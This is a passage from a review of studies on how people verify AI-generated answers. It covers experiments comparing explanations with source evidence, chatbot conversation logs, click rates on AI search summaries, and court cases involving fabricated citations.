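In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that people relied too much on explanations. They had 162 people check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that the breeding success of a bird called the capercaillie had risen by 35%, when the article reported that predators had raided fewer nests.

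Only one of the three groups could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct verdict | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

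The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the acceptance rates suggest that the groups made different mistakes. The false acceptance rates can be worked out from the averages. Let r be the share of right answers accepted and f the share of wrong answers accepted. Since 70% of the answers were right:

Answers accepted = 0.7r + 0.3f

Correct verdicts = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r and gives:

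f = (answers accepted − correct verdicts + 0.3) / 0.6

- Full article: (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 26%
- Three passages: (0.647 − 0.831 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 19%
- Explanation: (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 60%

These estimates are computed from reported averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers in every group were wrong. They agree with a separate test in which Irons and colleagues found that people with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups.

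By the same equations, people accepted about 91% of right answers with the full article, 84% with passages and 98% with explanations. The values of d′, an index of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, are about 1.97, 1.87 and 1.83. By this measure, the groups did about equally well, and the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

That willingness would look like an advantage with a more accurate system. Suppose only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, and people accepted right answers and wrong answers each at the same rate as before. People with explanations would judge about 95% of the answers correctly, compared with 84% for people with passages, who would reject 15 right answers. But people with explanations would accept three of the wrong answers, while people with passages would accept one.

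Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. This made the set-up closer to consultancy than to an honest second opinion, although the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree or disagree, and they helped some AI judges catch more errors.

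Passages worked less well for answers drawn from several places in the article. For short facts, such as the location of a study, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. People with passages accepted fewer of these longer answers, perhaps because three paragraphs often weren't enough to confirm them. The patient's dose is this kind of answer because it depends on a dosing table, a footnote about kidney function and warnings about her other drugs.

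### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a figure for the AI's certainty and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both explanations quoted the evidence. For each claim, people chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

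| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Each group considered only about 280 wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but an effect as large as the one in the experiment on threatened animals would have been obvious.

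People read far more of the evidence than they did in the experiments with links. Across all groups, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations reduced reading, since 83% of people in the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Some people used the explanations to catch mistakes, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

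The design may have encouraged both caution and reading. People could choose more research without penalty and without having found an error, so the false acceptance rate might have been higher than 35.5% if they had been required to decide. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance.

### Fetching evidence and recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues suggest that passages did better than explanations because passages supply evidence without recommending a verdict. Research on automation has found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them, but become less alert to errors when it also makes the decision.

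Their own experiment can't fully test this, because the people who saw a recommendation also lost access to the article. The other experiments allow closer comparisons, in which people kept one kind of help and gained the other:

| What changed | Experiment | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation added to evidence | Si and colleagues | 46%, 57% |
| Explanation added to links | Kim and colleagues | 68%, 77% |
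| Explanation of verdict added to evidence | Warren and colleagues | 36%, 39% |
| Explanation of certainty added to evidence | Warren and colleagues | 36%, 32% |
| Evidence added to explanation | Si and colleagues | 65%, 57% |
| Links added to explanation | Kim and colleagues | 83%, 77% |

Evidence reduced false acceptance by about 6 to 8 points when people already had an explanation, though the reduction in the small experiment with Wikipedia passages wasn't statistically significant. Explanations raised false acceptance by 9 to 11 points in two experiments and made little difference in the third. The 11-point rise combines the effects of the explanation and ChatGPT's verdict, because people who saw only passages saw neither. These changes are much smaller than the gap of about 40 points between passages and explanations in the experiment on threatened animals. A recommendation therefore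 seems to do the most harm when it replaces the evidence.

The results for two-sided explanations support the idea that recommendations matter. These explanations included no passages to check, but they didn't recommend a single verdict either, and people resisted ChatGPT's errors about as well as they did with passages. But the explanations also helped people less when ChatGPT was right.

It is less clear why explanations did so little harm when the evidence was in the same window. Warren and colleagues suggest that quoting the evidence makes flaws easier to spot. But Si and colleagues' explanations also cited the passages shown beside them, and people still accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts. The amount of reading may matter more. Comparing an answer with two documents takes less effort than comparing it with ten Wikipedia passages, or with three web pages that the reader has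 to open and search. However, none of these experiments varied only the amount of reading.

All four experiments that measured verdicts gave people evidence that was generally sound, though sometimes incomplete. The two that used bad links or random citations measured only trust. These experiments therefore don't show how often people accept a wrong answer when the source beside it is also wrong.

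Results from Warren and colleagues weakly suggest that people would struggle to spot an outdated source. The researchers hid the publishers' names, and many participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the documents without them. Some tried to judge reliability from the writing, and often took statistics as a good sign. But a dosing table is full of figures even when it is ten years out of date.

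## Observations of how people check AI answers in use

Participants in the experiments were asked to judge answers, often for pay. Someone using a chatbot at home or at work has to think of checking without being asked, usually in the middle of another task. Records of ordinary use can show how often people check, but rarely whether the answer was right, so they can't give a false acceptance rate.

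### Conversation logs

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations, one that people had shared publicly and one recorded from ChatGPT users with their consent. Each exchange pairs an answer with the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user engaged with it. An AI model classified these users' messages. Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of cases, either by checking it ("What is your source?") or by correcting it.

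Words that invoke an authority, such as "research" or "experts", appeared in 31.9% of these answers, but a web address appeared in only 1.33%. Removing the answers that the word search wrongly flagged would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low, because the collections didn't always keep the links users saw. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, which normally lists its sources, had a web address.

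The 28.7% figure could understate how often people check. The logs don't record clicks, searches in another tab or doubts that users keep to themselves, and the study leaves out the last answer in each conversation. If the gabapentin patient read her dose, closed the chat and phoned a pharmacist, her check wouldn't appear in the data. If she phoned and then came back to ask about side effects, she would probably be counted as having accepted the dose.

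It could also be too high, because some users learn that an answer is wrong without setting out to check it, for example when a program crashes. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing request.

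Every check in the logs is a question to the assistant that gave the answer. In their next message after a check, users accepted the assistant's reply 43.8% of the time and questioned it again 39.3% of the time. The logs don't show whether the users who accepted the reply had received a good reason to.

Users were more likely to question answers that contained web addresses. Relative to acceptances, checks were about 1.7 times as common after such answers, and challenges about 1.9 times as common. This association doesn't show that links make people more careful, because someone who doubts an answer may ask for links and then go on doubting the reply that contains them. Displayed reasoning was more strongly associated with challenges than with checks in one collection, and the reverse was true in the other.

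### Clicks on cited sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used March 2025 browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

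The 1% covers only the first three links cited in each summary. The researchers identified which pages had summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some people may have seen different results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after they adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They caution that their data can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

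*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2026 on whether Google's AI summaries reduce clicks. The 1,065 participants, all in the US, installed a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. By then, about 42% of searches produced a summary. On those searches, people clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search when they could see the summary and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the summaries cut these clicks by about 38%. A later account by Agarwal and Sen puts the cut at 39.8% and adds that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. Pew's 1% was a share of visits, not clicks, so the 8% doesn't mean that people had begun clicking these links more often.

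A low click rate may have causes other than blind trust. People often search for things that hardly matter, or that they half know already. Some compare the summary with the ordinary results below it, and others search again in different words. Someone who thinks a summary is wrong may ignore it. Clicking is uncommon on ordinary search pages too, at 15%.

The drop in clicks in the experiment shows that people visited fewer websites, but some of the lost visits would have been to find an answer rather than to check one. Without a summary, a person often has to open a page to get any answer at all.

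Still, a click rate of 1% limits how many errors the links can help people catch. If 5% of summaries contained a serious error, and every click happened to be on one of those summaries, people would open a source for only a fifth of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had links opened at least one in about a quarter of cases. The tasks were very different, but the gap suggests that laboratory studies may overstate how much people use links.

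### When people decide to check

Click data doesn't show why people check some answers and not others. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, to describe in writing how they used ChatGPT and similar systems. Of those who used them, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

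These figures probably overstate how much people check. Some participants who said they always verified answers also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the users already knew that chatbots make things up. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

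People's reasons for checking may be more informative than the percentages. Many checked answers when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in university work, but not when they asked everyday questions. One participant was more likely to check when the stakes were high, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. Others relied on a gut feeling that something was wrong.

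It makes sense for people to check answers when the stakes are high, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong. If they check only when an answer seems odd, they will miss wrong answers that seem convincing. The gabapentin patient would have good reason to check her dose, since a mistake could hurt her and she can't judge the dose herself. But if she waited for the answer to look strange, she might never call the pharmacist.

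*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. The review covers studies of people who use AI mainly to get something done, such as choosing a car or finding medical information. Nearly all of the 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. So when people in these studies reject a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they found the error or just distrusted the system.

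General warnings did little in these studies. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were about as likely to take its diagnostic advice as students who didn't see it. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and helped people spot errors on three kinds of task. A note that chatbots often misjudge doses for people with weak kidneys might likewise help a patient more than a reminder that chatbots can be wrong.

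A more accurate model may not be enough either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers are trained to look up the cases they cite, so they are a useful test of whether people check when they know how. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated items of case law for *Mata*.

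The database grew from about 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

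Checking whether a case exists is easy, and Hicks describes a free tool that does it from the citation. The effort of checking therefore can't explain much of this failure, unless the lawyers also saw little to gain. They may not have expected a case with a name, a court and a date to be invented. Some may have trusted specialist legal software, although a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found false material in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers.

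People who learn of a specific error don't always check the work properly. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks but left its inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

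Invented citations have also appeared in legal decisions. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. The next month, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in that case.

These cases show that being able to check citations doesn't ensure that lawyers check them, but they don't show how often lawyers fail to. The database mostly covers cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. A lawyer who looked up ten citations, found two fakes and deleted them would not appear in it, and neither would one whose fake citation nobody noticed. Social Science Space points out that the recorded cases are very few compared with all the litigation in US courts. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't consider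 invented citations a major problem.

Scientific papers offer a fuller record because researchers can check references whether or not anyone has complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

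The number of court cases recorded each quarter has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Delays in recording cases may explain some of the fall. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database had only about 712 at the end of 2025. More than 200 older cases seem to have been added late, so the counts for recent quarters may rise too.

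Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before but have fewer invented cases to miss. Hicks points to mistakes that are harder to spot, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't make or relying on a decision that a court has since set aside. In both examples, a lookup tool would confirm that the cited case exists.
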